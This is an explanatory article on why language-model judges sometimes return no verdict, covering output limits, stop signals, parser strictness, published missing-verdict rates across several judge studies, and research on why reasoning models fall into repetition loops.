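# When an AI judge never reaches a verdict: non-termination and missing labels in model-graded evaluation

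## What does it mean for an AI judge to finish without a verdict?

Companies and researchers now use language models, called *judges*, to grade the output of other language models. A judge reads one piece of text, or two side by side, along with instructions on what to decide. It then returns a *verdict*, which is one answer from a small fixed set, such as pass or fail, or a score from 1 to 10. The practice is cheap and fast, and it has displaced human annotation across much of model evaluation, according to *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of how far a judge's verdicts depend on the wording of its instructions. Sometimes, though, a judge produces a great deal of text without giving a verdict.

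In an invented example, a pharmacy's chatbot has a rule against recommending doses. A customer asks about ibuprofen, and the chatbot replies that most adults follow the dose on the packet. The judge must answer yes or no to whether this reply breaks the rule. It first decides yes, because the reply steers the customer towards a particular dose, then no, because the reply names no figure, then yes again, because the rule does not mention figures. It keeps switching until its output reaches the maximum length for the call and breaks off mid-sentence. A program looks for a final "yes" or "no" in the agreed place, finds neither, and leaves the item blank in the results.

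A dropped connection, a refusal or a misspelled answer could have left the same missing label. Telling these causes apart requires knowing something about what happens inside a single call to the judge.

### One call, step by step

The call begins with a prompt containing the instructions, the text to judge, the answers the judge may give, and often a rubric (a list of criteria). One JudgeSense prompt reads, "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." In the longer prompt from *TrustJudge* (2025), a study of inconsistency in judges, the judge must write a short explanation comparing two assistants' replies, then a letter in square brackets: A or B for the better assistant, or C for a tie. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used both styles. Some of its templates require step-by-step reasoning and then a line of the form "Score: X", while others require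 only a single integer.

If the judge is a reasoning model, it then writes a *reasoning trace*, text in which it works through the problem before answering. Other models can do similar work in a visible explanation if the prompt asks for one. The verdict comes afterwards, in the verdict field, the spot the prompt reserves for it. Because the verdict comes last, output that is cut short will usually lack one.

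Next, a *parser* searches the reply for the verdict and turns it into a *label*, the value that the dataset stores for the item. Parsers vary in strictness, so the same reply can count as a verdict in one study and as a blank in another. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, uses a fairly strict parser that does not infer verdicts from free text. It also rejects missing, ambiguous or conflicting decisions, answer templates that the judge copied without filling in ("A/B/Tie"), and any reply longer than 10,000 characters.

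*SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small and large judges, extracts verdicts more leniently. Its parser tries six patterns in order of decreasing confidence, starting with a verdict inside a formatted box. If the first five fail, it takes the last "correct" or "incorrect" in the text as the verdict. If the text broke off mid-argument, this rule could record whichever verdict the judge was discussing at that point.

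The parser can also be a language model. In *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a benchmark on national security and public safety, a second model reads the judge's free-form evaluation and extracts a true-or-false verdict for each question. The second model's prompt requires exactly one verdict per question and provides no way to mark a verdict as missing. If the judge's evaluation is incomplete, the second model must either break the format or make up a verdict.

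### The output limit and the stop signal

Language models write in *tokens*, chunks of text that are often a word or part of a word. Each call has an *output limit*, the maximum number of tokens the model may generate. When the model reaches this limit, generation stops, even mid-sentence.

Reasoning usually counts against this limit, even when the user never sees it. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, the limit covers both the reasoning and the final answer, and a problem may take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. A call can therefore use up the limit on reasoning and return no visible text, and the customer still pays for it. OpenAI advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens.

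Judge studies have often set lower token limits. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave every judge 1,024 tokens. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how much a judge's verdicts vary between repeated runs, gave its judges 4,096. When the reasoning and answer together exceeded the limit, the reply was cut off before the verdict, leaving the parser nothing to extract.

The interface reports why generation ended in a separate field, the *stop signal*. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists separate values for a natural ending, the output limit (`max_tokens`), a refusal, and a full context window, which is the model's total space for input and output. OpenAI's interface marks a reply that hit the limit as "incomplete" and gives the reason. Another common label for hitting the limit is a finish reason of "length", which Arize, a company that makes evaluation software, tells users to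 look for in their logs if they suspect that a token limit has spoiled an evaluation.

The signal can be wrong. *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a reply that broke off under a 200-token limit but came back marked as complete, with no reason attached. One report is little evidence of how common this is, but it is easy to guard against by comparing the number of tokens generated with the limit.

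A judge can reach the limit and still have given a verdict. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) audited a metric in which a judge must approve the reasoning behind each correct answer to a mathematics problem. Two of the judges, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, reached the limit on some items. Most of Qwen3.6's cut-off replies already contained a verdict, while Gemma 4's rarely did. Anyone counting missing verdicts therefore needs the parser's result as well as the stop signal.

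### Six causes of a missing verdict

A *no-verdict outcome* is any judge call that ends without a verdict the parser can read. The table lists six causes and the evidence for each in a call's log.

| Cause | What happened | Evidence in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model or a safety filter declined the task | A refusal signal, often with an empty reply |
| Interface error | The request failed | An error code in place of a stop signal |
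| Unreadable answer | The judge finished, but in a form that the parser rejects | A natural ending and a parser failure |
| Limit too small | Ordinary reasoning needed more room | The limit signal, with reasoning still making progress |
| Verbatim loop | The same wording recurred until the limit | The limit signal and a high repetition count |
| Oscillation | The reasoning moved back and forth between verdicts | The limit signal and repeated changes of side |

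Anthropic's interface returns a refusal as a successful response, whereas a failed request returns an error code, such as 429 for too many requests or 500 for a server fault. A script that checks only for errors will therefore pass refusals on to the parser. Providers also spell the refusal signal differently, so Bellibatlu and colleagues, who record refusals separately from malformed output, keep a list of every accepted spelling. If a judge declined in ordinary prose and the provider didn't flag it, they would still count the reply as malformed.

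A judge that gives an unreadable answer has ended its reply naturally, usually leaving text that a person can inspect, but sometimes the reply is empty. Anthropic describes empty replies of two or three tokens that are marked as natural endings, typically after the model receives the result of a tool call. An empty reply alone is therefore weak evidence that a judge ran out of tokens.

The other three causes produce the same stop signal, so telling them apart requires reading the reasoning itself. If the limit was too small, the judge is still adding new steps or evidence when the trace breaks off. Rerunning with a higher limit is a useful check. Taşaltı and colleagues tried this with models that were solving problems rather than judging them. On English competition problems, raising the limit to about 64,000 tokens cut the share of runs that hit it from 84–90% to 9–18%. Most of the original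 cut-offs seem to have come from long solutions rather than from models that were permanently stuck.

Mechanical tests can detect verbatim loops. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) counts a response as looping only if some sequence of 30 tokens occurs at least 20 times. A looser test, which required a sequence of 10 tokens to occur 10 times, caught many more responses, but nearly all the extra ones the researchers inspected were harmless, such as a solution that kept reusing one formula.

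Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, require that the run reach its limit and that its wording be unusually repetitive. To measure repetition, they calculate the most frequent phrase's share of all phrases of the same length, for lengths of two, three and four tokens. They divide each share by its average in normal responses, and the largest of the three ratios must be at least 2. Either test would need checking on ordinary judge traces before being used for judges, since a judge comparing two replies has good reason to repeat their names and the words of the rubric.

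Oscillation is harder to detect because the wording can change every time. The nearest category in Zhang and colleagues' scheme is "excessive reflection", which means more than five episodes of reconsideration where the later ones return to much the same doubts. In one of their examples, a model had to calculate how many bandages a nurses' station started with and explain why 19 was the wrong answer, but its equations gave 19. It repeatedly rechecked the equations and the timing of deliveries until it reached 16,384 tokens, without giving a final answer or repeating a fixed phrase.

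This resembles the pharmacy case, but the model was solving a problem, not judging, and the prompt came from a method for provoking runaway reasoning. *Inferring Events from Time Series using Language Models* (2025) contains an example that did not involve an attack, in which a model corrected itself 18 times without reaching a final answer, but that model was not judging either. No study appears to have isolated oscillation in judges, so its description is currently based on models doing other tasks.

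Excessive reflection is also a broader category than oscillation. A model can return to one doubt twenty times while leaning towards the same answer throughout, but oscillation requires the favoured verdict to change and change back. Heavy reconsideration does not always continue to the limit. Another of Zhang and colleagues' models kept questioning its correct answer to a sum about chocolate bars, then stopped by itself after 2,583 tokens. Oscillation can overlap with verbatim looping when a judge repeats the same two paragraphs, one for each side. Zhang and colleagues classify any run that meets both descriptions as a loop, so some oscillation would be counted as looping under their rule.

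All of this assumes that someone can read the trace. OpenAI does not expose its models' raw reasoning, only the number of reasoning tokens and, on request, a summary. The log for such a judge can show that it used 8,000 tokens for reasoning, but not reliably whether it was making steady progress, looping or arguing back and forth. The last three rows of the table then become a single category, in which the judge reached the limit for an unknown reason.

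### Why a cut-off run leaves the decision open

*Non-termination* means that the judge is still generating text when the interface cuts it off at the output limit. Despite the name, we can't tell from a log whether the judge would ever have finished. A trace cut off at 8,000 tokens might have reached a verdict at token 8,050, at token 40,000, or never. If the trace has become repetitive, an early verdict is less likely but still possible.

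Taşaltı and colleagues count a judgment that reaches the limit without a verdict as neither an approval nor a rejection. To see how much these cases could matter, they recalculated the metric counting them all as approvals. They treat the resulting change as an upper bound on the effect of the limit, because some of the judgments would have ended in rejection if the limit had been higher.

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) explains why the last position a judge takes in a trace can be a misleading guide to its decision. At any point in a reasoning trace there are two probabilities: that the answer the model would give if stopped now is correct, and that the answer it would eventually give is correct. They can differ because a model can reach a correct answer and then abandon it. If the pharmacy judge was arguing for "yes" when its text broke off, that is some evidence of what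 it would have answered at that moment, but much weaker evidence of its eventual answer.

"Non-termination" therefore always means that the judge did not finish within a particular limit, and a count of such cases should include that limit. A judge that fails to finish within 1,024 tokens may simply write long explanations. Failing to finish within 16,384 tokens is more surprising, but it still doesn't prove that the judge could never decide.

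### "Unclear" and "tie" are verdicts

A judge that answers "tie" has concluded that neither reply is better. "Unclear" is also a conclusion if the instructions allow it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of fact-checking judges, permits four verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is insufficient, or conflicts. A judge that returns "conflicting" has reported that the evidence points both ways, while a judge that argues for both sides until it reaches its limit may have met the same difficulty but returns no verdict.

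Whether "unclear" counts as a verdict depends on the prompt. Under the JudgeSense instruction to answer only YES or NO, a judge that replies "unclear" has finished, but its answer is unreadable because it isn't one of the permitted options. If the prompt had listed "unclear" as an option, the same reply would be a valid verdict.

In pairwise comparisons, PRIMEAPE's parser stores a recognised expression of a tie as Tie and marks a missing or contradictory decision as invalid. Storing invalid decisions as ties would wrongly imply that the judge had found the two replies equally good.

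## How often do AI judges return no verdict?

Published rates of missing verdicts range from more than half of all judgments to almost none. The highest rates come from early reasoning models checking mathematics. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal et al., 2025) found that the smallest of these models gave no readable verdict on more than half of the solutions it checked. At the low end, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby et al., 2026) reports no empty replies or failed requests when GPT-5.4 marked 486,620 answers to cybersecurity questions.

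Two other studies fall between these extremes. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara et al., 2026) tested whether judges prefer one of two identical texts and also counted invalid replies. *PRIMEAPE*, the multilingual benchmark with the fairly strict parser, reports the share of valid verdicts for twelve judges.

The table lists each rate under the most specific cause the study supports. "Causes pooled" means the count may mix cut-off replies, bad formatting and other failures. A dash means no separate figure is available.

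| Study and judge | Task | Output limit (tokens) | Calls | Cut off at limit | Unreadable format | Causes pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues: R1-Qwen-1.5B | Check a maths solution | – | About 2,000 | – | – | 51.4–55.1% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | Same | – | About 2,000 | – | – | 18.2–20.9% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | Same | – | About 2,000 | – | – | 13.3–18.6% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Same | – | About 2,000 | – | – | 7.9–10.9% |
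| *PRIMEAPE*: Phi-4-mini | Compare two replies on five criteria | 65,536 | 2,205 | – | – | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Same | 32,768 | 2,205 | – | – | 26.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Same | 16,384 | 2,205 | – | – | 25.7% |
| Mean of all twelve judges | Same | 16,384–65,536 | 26,460 | – | – | 9.5% |
| Usami and colleagues: gpt-oss-20b | Compare two replies | – | 612 | – | – | 5.4% |
| Devstral Small 2 | Same | 2,048 | 612 | 0 | 34.5% | 0 |
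| Nemotron 3 Super | Compare two programs | 2,048 | 960 | 0.1% (one call) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss-120b | Same | 2,048 | 1,920 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Berriche and colleagues: GPT-5.4 | Mark an answer against a key | – | 486,620 | – | – | Under 0.01% |

### Reasoning models checking mathematics

A process reward model grades a solution step by step, so that a system can pick the most promising of several attempts. Khalifa and colleagues wanted to build one from models that reason at length, and first tried four such models without modifying them. Three were Qwen models trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and the fourth was QwQ-32B-Preview, released in November 2024. All four are now old and three are small, so their rates of missing verdicts are weak evidence about current judges.

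Each judge read a problem and a proposed solution from one of the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, a dataset that labels the first wrong step in each solution. The judge had to comment on every step, then write "yes" or "no" in a box to show whether the solution was correct. The share of missing verdicts fell as the models got larger, from 51–55% for the smallest to 8–11% for QwQ. QwQ's rate on the OmniMath problems is uncertain because it is 10.9% in one of the paper's tables and 3.2% in another, with the same prompt and accuracy.

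The researchers describe three ways judges failed to return a verdict. Some finished but gave output in the wrong form, for example because they tried to solve the problem themselves instead of grading the solution. Some kept reasoning until the token budget ran out, which the researchers call overthinking. Others got stuck in a loop, trying one checking method after another. The paper gives no separate count for any of these failures.

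Trace lengths suggest that judges often hit a token limit. For the 14-billion-parameter judge, traces that led to an accurate verdict were mostly under 3,000 tokens. Inaccurate ones varied widely in length, with a sharp spike between 7,000 and 8,000 tokens. The researchers give a limit of 8,192 tokens for the judges they later trained, and a similar limit here would produce a spike at about that length.

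The paper also includes two traces in which a judge got stuck. In one, QwQ was checking a sum of three values of a function when it began repeating, word for word, a single exclamation about the problem statement.

The other trace, from the 14-billion-parameter judge, looks more like the pharmacy example. The problem asked for the value of a continued fraction, a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on without end. The judge found an algebra mistake in step 6 and concluded that the solution was flawed from there on. It then worked out the answer for itself in two ways, getting √2 by algebra and about 1 + √2 by arithmetic. It kept redefining its terms to find out which was right, and kept arriving back at the same equation. (The answer is √2, while 1 + √2 is the value of the first denominator.)

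The judge had enough to answer "no" once it found the mistake in step 6. In the printed trace, it wavers over the answer to the problem but never goes back to treating the solution as correct. So this trace doesn't show a judge alternating between verdicts, although it comes closer to that than the other trace does.

The wording of the task also changed how often verdicts were missing. In one variant, QwQ had to find the number of the first wrong step before answering yes or no. On the OlympiadBench problems, this raised its missing verdicts from 7.9% to 18.3%, but it also raised its F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100, from 50.6 to 65.4. A third variant, which required a separate decision on each step, had the fewest missing verdicts (6.4%) and the lowest F1 (40.1).

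### What fine-tuning changed

Khalifa and colleagues then trained the four models on examples of good checking. They had QwQ write critiques of solutions whose steps people had already labelled right or wrong. They kept 1,000 critiques that had a readable label for every step, agreed with the human labels and were no longer than 4,096 tokens. These averaged about 1,040 tokens. Training the 14-billion-parameter model took an hour and a half on one graphics processor.

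In the three models derived from DeepSeek-R1, missing verdicts fell to between 1.1% and 2.4%. Most of the 14-billion-parameter judge's traces were now between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long, and the spike near 8,000 was largely gone. Because the training examples were all short, well formed and correct, it is unclear from this experiment which of these qualities mattered most.

QwQ was the exception. Its rate of missing verdicts rose from 7.9% to 15.1% on OlympiadBench. On OmniMath the rate ended at 7.9%, which is a fall or a rise depending on which of the two earlier figures is right. The researchers found QwQ hard to train with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They expected training the whole model to solve the problem. But the 14-billion-parameter model improved a great deal under LoRA, so the method can't be the whole explanation.

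Accuracy improved by more than the recovered verdicts can explain. QwQ's F1 on OlympiadBench rose from 50.6 to 73.1 even though its missing verdicts nearly doubled, so the verdicts it did give must have improved. The smallest model's F1 rose from 5.0, far below the 39.1 expected from random guessing, to 76.3.

### Missing verdicts that length can't explain

Phi-4-mini had the most missing verdicts of any judge in *PRIMEAPE* and one of the highest output limits. *PRIMEAPE* doesn't break down invalid verdicts by cause, but its totals allow a rough check on how many could have come from non-termination.

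Across all experiments, the twelve judges made 396,900 calls and produced about 50 million output tokens, or roughly 126 per call. The lowest output limit for any judge was 16,384 tokens, so at most about 3,050 calls, or 0.8% of the total, could have reached their limit. On average, the judges failed to give 7% to 10% of the expected verdicts, depending on the experiment, so most of the missing verdicts must have another cause. The token total may leave out hidden reasoning, but the three judges with the most missing verdicts don't use hidden reasoning.

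Formatting errors are a likely cause of missing verdicts. When the judges gave verdicts on all five criteria in one reply, only 76.9% of replies followed the requested format exactly, but the parser still recovered 90.5% of the verdicts. The gap was widest for Phi-4-mini when it judged one criterion at a time. Only 8.1% of its replies had the right format, but the parser found a verdict in 69.3%. If the parser had accepted only the exact format, Phi-4-mini's failure rate would have been 92% instead of 31%.

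Usami and colleagues report a case in which formatting caused all the missing verdicts. They told Devstral Small 2, a model they ran on their own computer, to write no reasoning and to return a single JSON object (machine-readable text) naming the winner as A, B or a tie. In 211 of 612 replies, the model wrapped the object in Markdown code fences, the marks that make text display as code, and the parser rejected it. No reply was empty or reached the 2,048-token output limit, and the average length was about seven tokens.

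A person could have read the winner in those replies, and a short script could have removed the fences. But the researchers had fixed their rules before the run and chose not to change them afterwards. The rules also allowed at most 1% of replies to be invalid, so they published no reliability results for this judge.

The fences appeared more often under some conditions than others. The parser rejected 188 of 306 responses when the instructions simply asked for the better reply, but 23 of 306 when they told the judge to choose a winner only if it had a material advantage. Under the first instruction, the parser rejected 22 of 102 responses when the two texts were identical and 166 of 204 when they differed. The judge may have fenced its choices of A or B but not its ties, which would fit both patterns. The researchers did not release the text of the judge's responses, so outsiders can't check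 this.

### Judges that nearly always answered

Berriche and colleagues gave their judge, GPT-5.4, a fairly easy task. Given a question, the correct answer and another model's response, it had to extract the response's final answer, mark it correct or incorrect, and justify the mark in one short sentence. Its output had the right structure in 100.00% of 414,520 calls on multiple-choice questions and 99.99% of 72,100 calls on open-ended ones. Fewer than one call in 10,000 needed a more lenient parser.

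Usami and colleagues saw a similar result when three judges compared short computer programs. Only one of 2,880 calls produced no verdict. In that call, Nemotron reached the 2,048-token limit and returned an empty reply. This is the only missing verdict in the table with a confirmed link to the output limit. The researchers had switched off reasoning in two judges, including Nemotron, and set it to low in the third.

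These low rates can't be credited to newer models alone, because the judges in both studies had to write very little and GPT-5.4 had an answer key. The mathematics judges had to work through each solution without a key, which gave them far more opportunity to get stuck. A fair test of whether the problem has gone away would be to give a current reasoning model the same mathematics task.

GPT-5.4's results also contain 1,733 entries that look like missing verdicts but are not. In these calls, the judge wrote "NONE" in place of an extracted answer to indicate that the response it was marking had never settled on one. In one example, Llama-3.3 had to assign a software flaw to a category in a standard list. It named the right category, then proposed and rejected two others, and never made a final choice. The judge marked the response incorrect, citing its unresolved contradictions.

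### How the set-up changes the rate

A judge's missing-verdict rate in one experiment does not reliably predict its rate in another. LLaMA-3.1-70B gave 97.9% of the expected verdicts in *PRIMEAPE*'s main experiment, but only 71.9% when the two replies appeared in the opposite order. Each condition had more than 2,000 comparisons, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Asking judges to explain their reasons before giving their five verdicts had mixed effects. The three judges with the most missing verdicts improved by 10.9 percentage points on average, but LLaMA-3.1-70B fell from 97.9% to 83.5%. Judging one criterion per call also helped some models and hurt others. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 73.2% to 94.0%, while LLaMA-3.1-70B fell to 81.0%. These changes largely cancelled out across all twelve judges, and the average stayed between 90% and 93% in every condition.

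Averages over languages can also mislead. PRIMEAPE gives its seven languages equal weight, so a judge that often returned no verdict in one of them could still have a respectable overall rate. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (Katzy, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to look at languages separately. The study compared judges' assessments with human labels for code comments that models wrote in Dutch, English, Greek, Polish and Chinese. The judges agreed with people more closely than other automatic measures did, but behaved inconsistently across languages. This finding is about the quality of the judgments, so it doesn't show that verdicts go missing more often outside English.

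Katzy and colleagues also split their 26 error types into related groups so that the judge had fewer labels to consider in each pass. PRIMEAPE's results suggest that smaller tasks like these won't reliably prevent missing verdicts, although PRIMEAPE used one criterion per call, which is not quite the same as a shorter list of labels.

Sometimes a single setting causes every failure. Berriche and colleagues found two such cases among models that were answering test questions rather than judging. One benchmark stopped generation at the first line break. Qwen3.6 always produced a line break in its opening reasoning, so it returned nothing and scored zero. When the researchers removed that setting and allowed enough output for the model to finish, it scored 85.9%. Another benchmark limited output to five tokens, but GPT-5.4's provider required a limit of at least 16, so all 2,189 requests failed.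 With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%. The same settings would also have prevented a judge from returning any verdict.

Researchers also disagree about how many missing verdicts are acceptable. Usami and colleagues set a ceiling of 1%. Xu and colleagues tolerated up to 7% when they altered a judge's internal activations to push its 1-to-10 scores up or down. For one of its checks, PRIMEAPE counted a judge as reliable if it gave at least 90% of its verdicts in each of four conditions. A judge missing 5% of its verdicts would fail Usami and colleagues' standard but could meet the other two.

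### What a single failure rate hides

A failure rate that combines unreadable verdicts with missing ones doesn't show whether a team should fix its parser, raise its output limit or replace its judge. Devstral's failure rate (34.5%) was much higher than R1-Qwen-14B's (13–19%), but Devstral had reached a verdict in every rejected reply, and deleting a few characters would have recovered them all. R1-Qwen-14B never reached a verdict in some of its replies, and the researchers had to retrain the model to get one.

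A failure rate of zero can also be misleading. In later experiments, Khalifa and colleagues let their trained judge reason for up to 8,192 tokens, then added the question "Is the solution correct?" and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. This method yields a score on every call, even if the judge reached the limit before it finished reasoning, so the scores alone don't show how many traces were cut off.

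How often judges oscillate between verdicts until they reach the token limit is unknown, because none of the four studies in the table counts these cases separately. Some may be included in the mathematics judges' missing verdicts, under either overthinking or looping, but the pooled rates give only an upper bound. For R1-Qwen-14B, that bound is 13–19% of judgments, and the true share could be close to zero. The one confirmed cut-off, Nemotron's, left an empty reply with no reasoning to examine.

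## Why do reasoning models get stuck in loops?

Judge studies rarely publish whole reasoning traces, so most of what researchers know about loops comes from studying models that solve math and programming problems. Loops arise partly from how all language models generate text and partly from how developers train models to reason at length.

### How repetition feeds itself

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far, including its own output. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model calculates new probabilities. Once a passage has appeared twice in a row, it becomes more likely to appear a third time.

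Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, measured this effect in 11 open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model texts in which one passage, usually a Wikipedia sentence, appeared up to 200 times in a row, and recorded the probability of each token that would continue the repetition. The probabilities rose steeply over the first few repetitions and then, in most models, kept rising slowly. Researchers usually attribute such copying to *induction heads*, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and raise the probability of whatever followed it.

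Whether a loop can end also depends on how the software picks each token. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most likely token. *Pure sampling* draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. *Top-p sampling* also draws at random, but only from the most likely tokens, keeping just enough of them to cover a set share of the probability, such as 90%.

Suppose the pharmacy judge has finished a paragraph about whether the reply recommends a dose. It can now repeat the paragraph or give its verdict. In the table, the probabilities are invented and each repetition counts as a single choice.

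| Time at the choice | Probability of repeating | Chance of a verdict: pure sampling | Top-p at 90% | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Second | 80% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Third | 95% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth and later | 99% | 1% | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a judge can either repeat a paragraph or give its verdict, and the probability of repeating is 60% at the first choice, 80% at the second, 95% at the third and 99% after that. Greedy decoding always picks the more likely option, so it never reaches the verdict. Top-p sampling with a 90% threshold can pick the verdict at the first two choices, but rules it out from the third onward because repeating alone exceeds the threshold. Pure sampling can pick the verdict at any choice, but about 46% of runs would repeat all of the first three times (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95), and about 17% would still be repeating after another 100 choices.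 If the paragraph is 40 tokens long, those 103 repeats take 4,120 tokens, which exceeds the 4,096-token limit for judges in *Pinned and Still Unstable*.

Real models behave in much the same way. Chen and Wang found that with top-p sampling at 90%, between 71% and 100% of the passages, depending on the model, had no available token that would break the loop at any point in the last ten repetitions. Under pure sampling, every passage still had one.

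However, models often keep looping even when they could choose a token that leads out of the loop. The researchers also asked two models for structured text, such as tables and JSON, 360 times each, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. With the developers' recommended settings, Qwen3-4B looped until the limit 59 times and Llama-3.1-8B 54 times. When the researchers stopped discarding unlikely tokens, the counts were still 53 and 40. They fell to 24 and 0 only when the researchers also raised the *temperature* from 0.6 to 1. Temperature controls how random the choice of token is. A setting of 0 amounts to greedy decoding, and higher settings make the model more likely to choose unlikely tokens.

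Structured text was more prone to loops than prose. With the recommended settings, loops of any length appeared in 21% of Qwen3-4B's structured outputs and in none of its prose. Judges often return JSON too, but it is usually a short object containing a verdict, which leaves less room for a repeating pattern to build up.

### Errors in learning

Self-reinforcement explains why a loop lasts, but not what starts it. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* traces the start to what a model failed to learn in training. The researchers gave nine open reasoning models the 2024 and 2025 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They collected 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens.

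The table gives the share of looping responses at temperature 0 for six of the models, under the criterion described earlier (30 tokens, 20 times) and two others.

| Model | 30 tokens, 20 times | 30 tokens, 60 times | 10 tokens, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 72% | 89% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 41% | 74% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 22% | 64% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 27% | 84% |
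| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 9% | 72% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 3% | 49% |

Larger models in the same family looped less under the two stricter criteria for looping; the loosest criterion mostly adds false alarms. The OpenThinker3 models were trained on QwQ-32B's reasoning, but the smaller one looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for QwQ. A model that had learned to copy QwQ perfectly would loop no more than QwQ does, so the researchers infer that errors in learning are a key cause of looping.

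Harder problems also produced more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to hard problems and 13% of its responses to easy ones. The two Phi-4 reasoning models were exceptions and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, presented it, and then endlessly repeated phrases such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." A judge that looped like this would have reached a decision but never output a verdict in the form the parser needs.

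The researchers trained small models from scratch on a maze-like task to see how learning errors could cause loops. A starting point leads to a junction with five paths, one of which leads to the goal. In the training examples, a walker steps towards the goal 70% of the time and goes back to the start 30%. Going back is easy to learn, but choosing the right path at the junction is very hard for this type of model.

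A model that can't tell the five paths apart splits the 70% evenly, giving each path 14%. Going back, at 30%, is then the most likely single move, so greedy decoding always picks it. The researchers call this *risk aversion*. At temperature 0, their trained model reached the goal in only 5.5% of mazes, while picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20%.

A second version of the task had no hard step. The walker chose among the five paths at random and went back only after a dead end. The trained model came close to the correct 20% for each path, but it slightly favoured one or two, and it tended to favour the same ones on each return to the junction. Greedy decoding turned this small bias into a loop, and the model reached the goal only 44% of the time. (The researchers have since corrected an error in these maze experiments and retrained the models. All the maze figures here are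 the corrected ones.)

### Does a higher temperature cure the cause?

In the maze with no hard step, raising the temperature solved the problem almost completely. Accuracy rose to about 99%, and at temperature 1 the model's walks were no longer than those in its training examples.

Raising the temperature did much less for risk aversion. The researchers tested this by training a model on examples that sometimes explored wrong paths, so that it could learn to try another path after a failure. At temperature 1, the model reached the goal in 72% of mazes and took 67 tokens on average, while a perfect learner would need about 25. The higher temperature broke up the loops, but the model still gave the right move too little probability.

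Real models look more like this second case. At higher temperatures, the OpenThinker3 models largely stopped looping but still wrote much longer responses than QwQ. The researchers therefore call raising the temperature a stopgap. They suggest changing the training instead, for instance by adding hints at the points in a teacher's reasoning that the student finds hard.

Their closest look at a real loop gives some support to this account. While calculating a probability about pairs of letters, the student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, got stuck restating that each pair is in alphabetical order. The researchers cut its trace just before the final loop and had the student and QwQ each continue from there 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of QwQ's continuations contained an insight needed for the solution, compared with one of the student's, so the student could have made progress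 from that point but was very unlikely to.

QwQ could also get stuck in a loop. On another problem, OpenThinker3 made the same mistake several times, moved on, and then got stuck listing sums. When QwQ took over at the first contradiction, it fixed the mistake in all five greedy continuations. When it took over at the later point, it got stuck in the same loop as OpenThinker3 in all five. The repetitive text may have caused QwQ to loop when it would otherwise have coped, but the later step may also have been harder, and this is a single problem.

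### What happens just before a loop

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked for warning signs of looping. They built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops. Some require long arithmetic, such as computing a square root to hundreds of decimal places. Others are puzzles with many dependent steps, such as working out which of 30 people in a circle are lying.

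The researchers distinguish two forms of repetition. In a *numerical loop*, a group of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens, which is longer than any answer should require. In a *statement loop*, a sentence or group of sentences repeats. Numerical loops affected all types of model, but statement loops occurred mainly in reasoning models. At a temperature of 0.6, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got into statement loops on 45% of the problems, while no model tuned only to follow instructions exceeded 3%. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two closed models from 2025, did so on 0.3% with reasoning on.

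Raising the temperature reduced statement loops more than numerical loops. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the rate of statement loops fell from 61% at a temperature of 0.1 to 45% at 0.6 and 4% at 1. The rate of numerical loops fell from 31% to 17% and then barely changed. In Phi-4-reasoning, numerical loops rose from 20% to 39% as the temperature increased. The runs at higher temperatures could also keep more candidate tokens, so temperature may not account for the whole change.

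Duan and colleagues report no clear link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict the AIME results. The disagreement shrinks when statement loops and numerical loops are counted separately. Between the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, statement loops fell from 10% to 4% while numerical loops rose from 19% to 26%, so the total barely changed. Statement loops matter more for judges because judges seldom have to write out hundreds of digits.

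In statement loops, the reasoning often began to repeat before the wording did. The researchers sorted each trace's sentences into 200 groups based on the model's internal activations, which tended to put sentences with similar content in the same group. In the traces they display, the model starts cycling through the same few groups while its wording still varies. Many of these sentences express an impasse, for example, "This is getting too complicated. Maybe I need to approach this differently."

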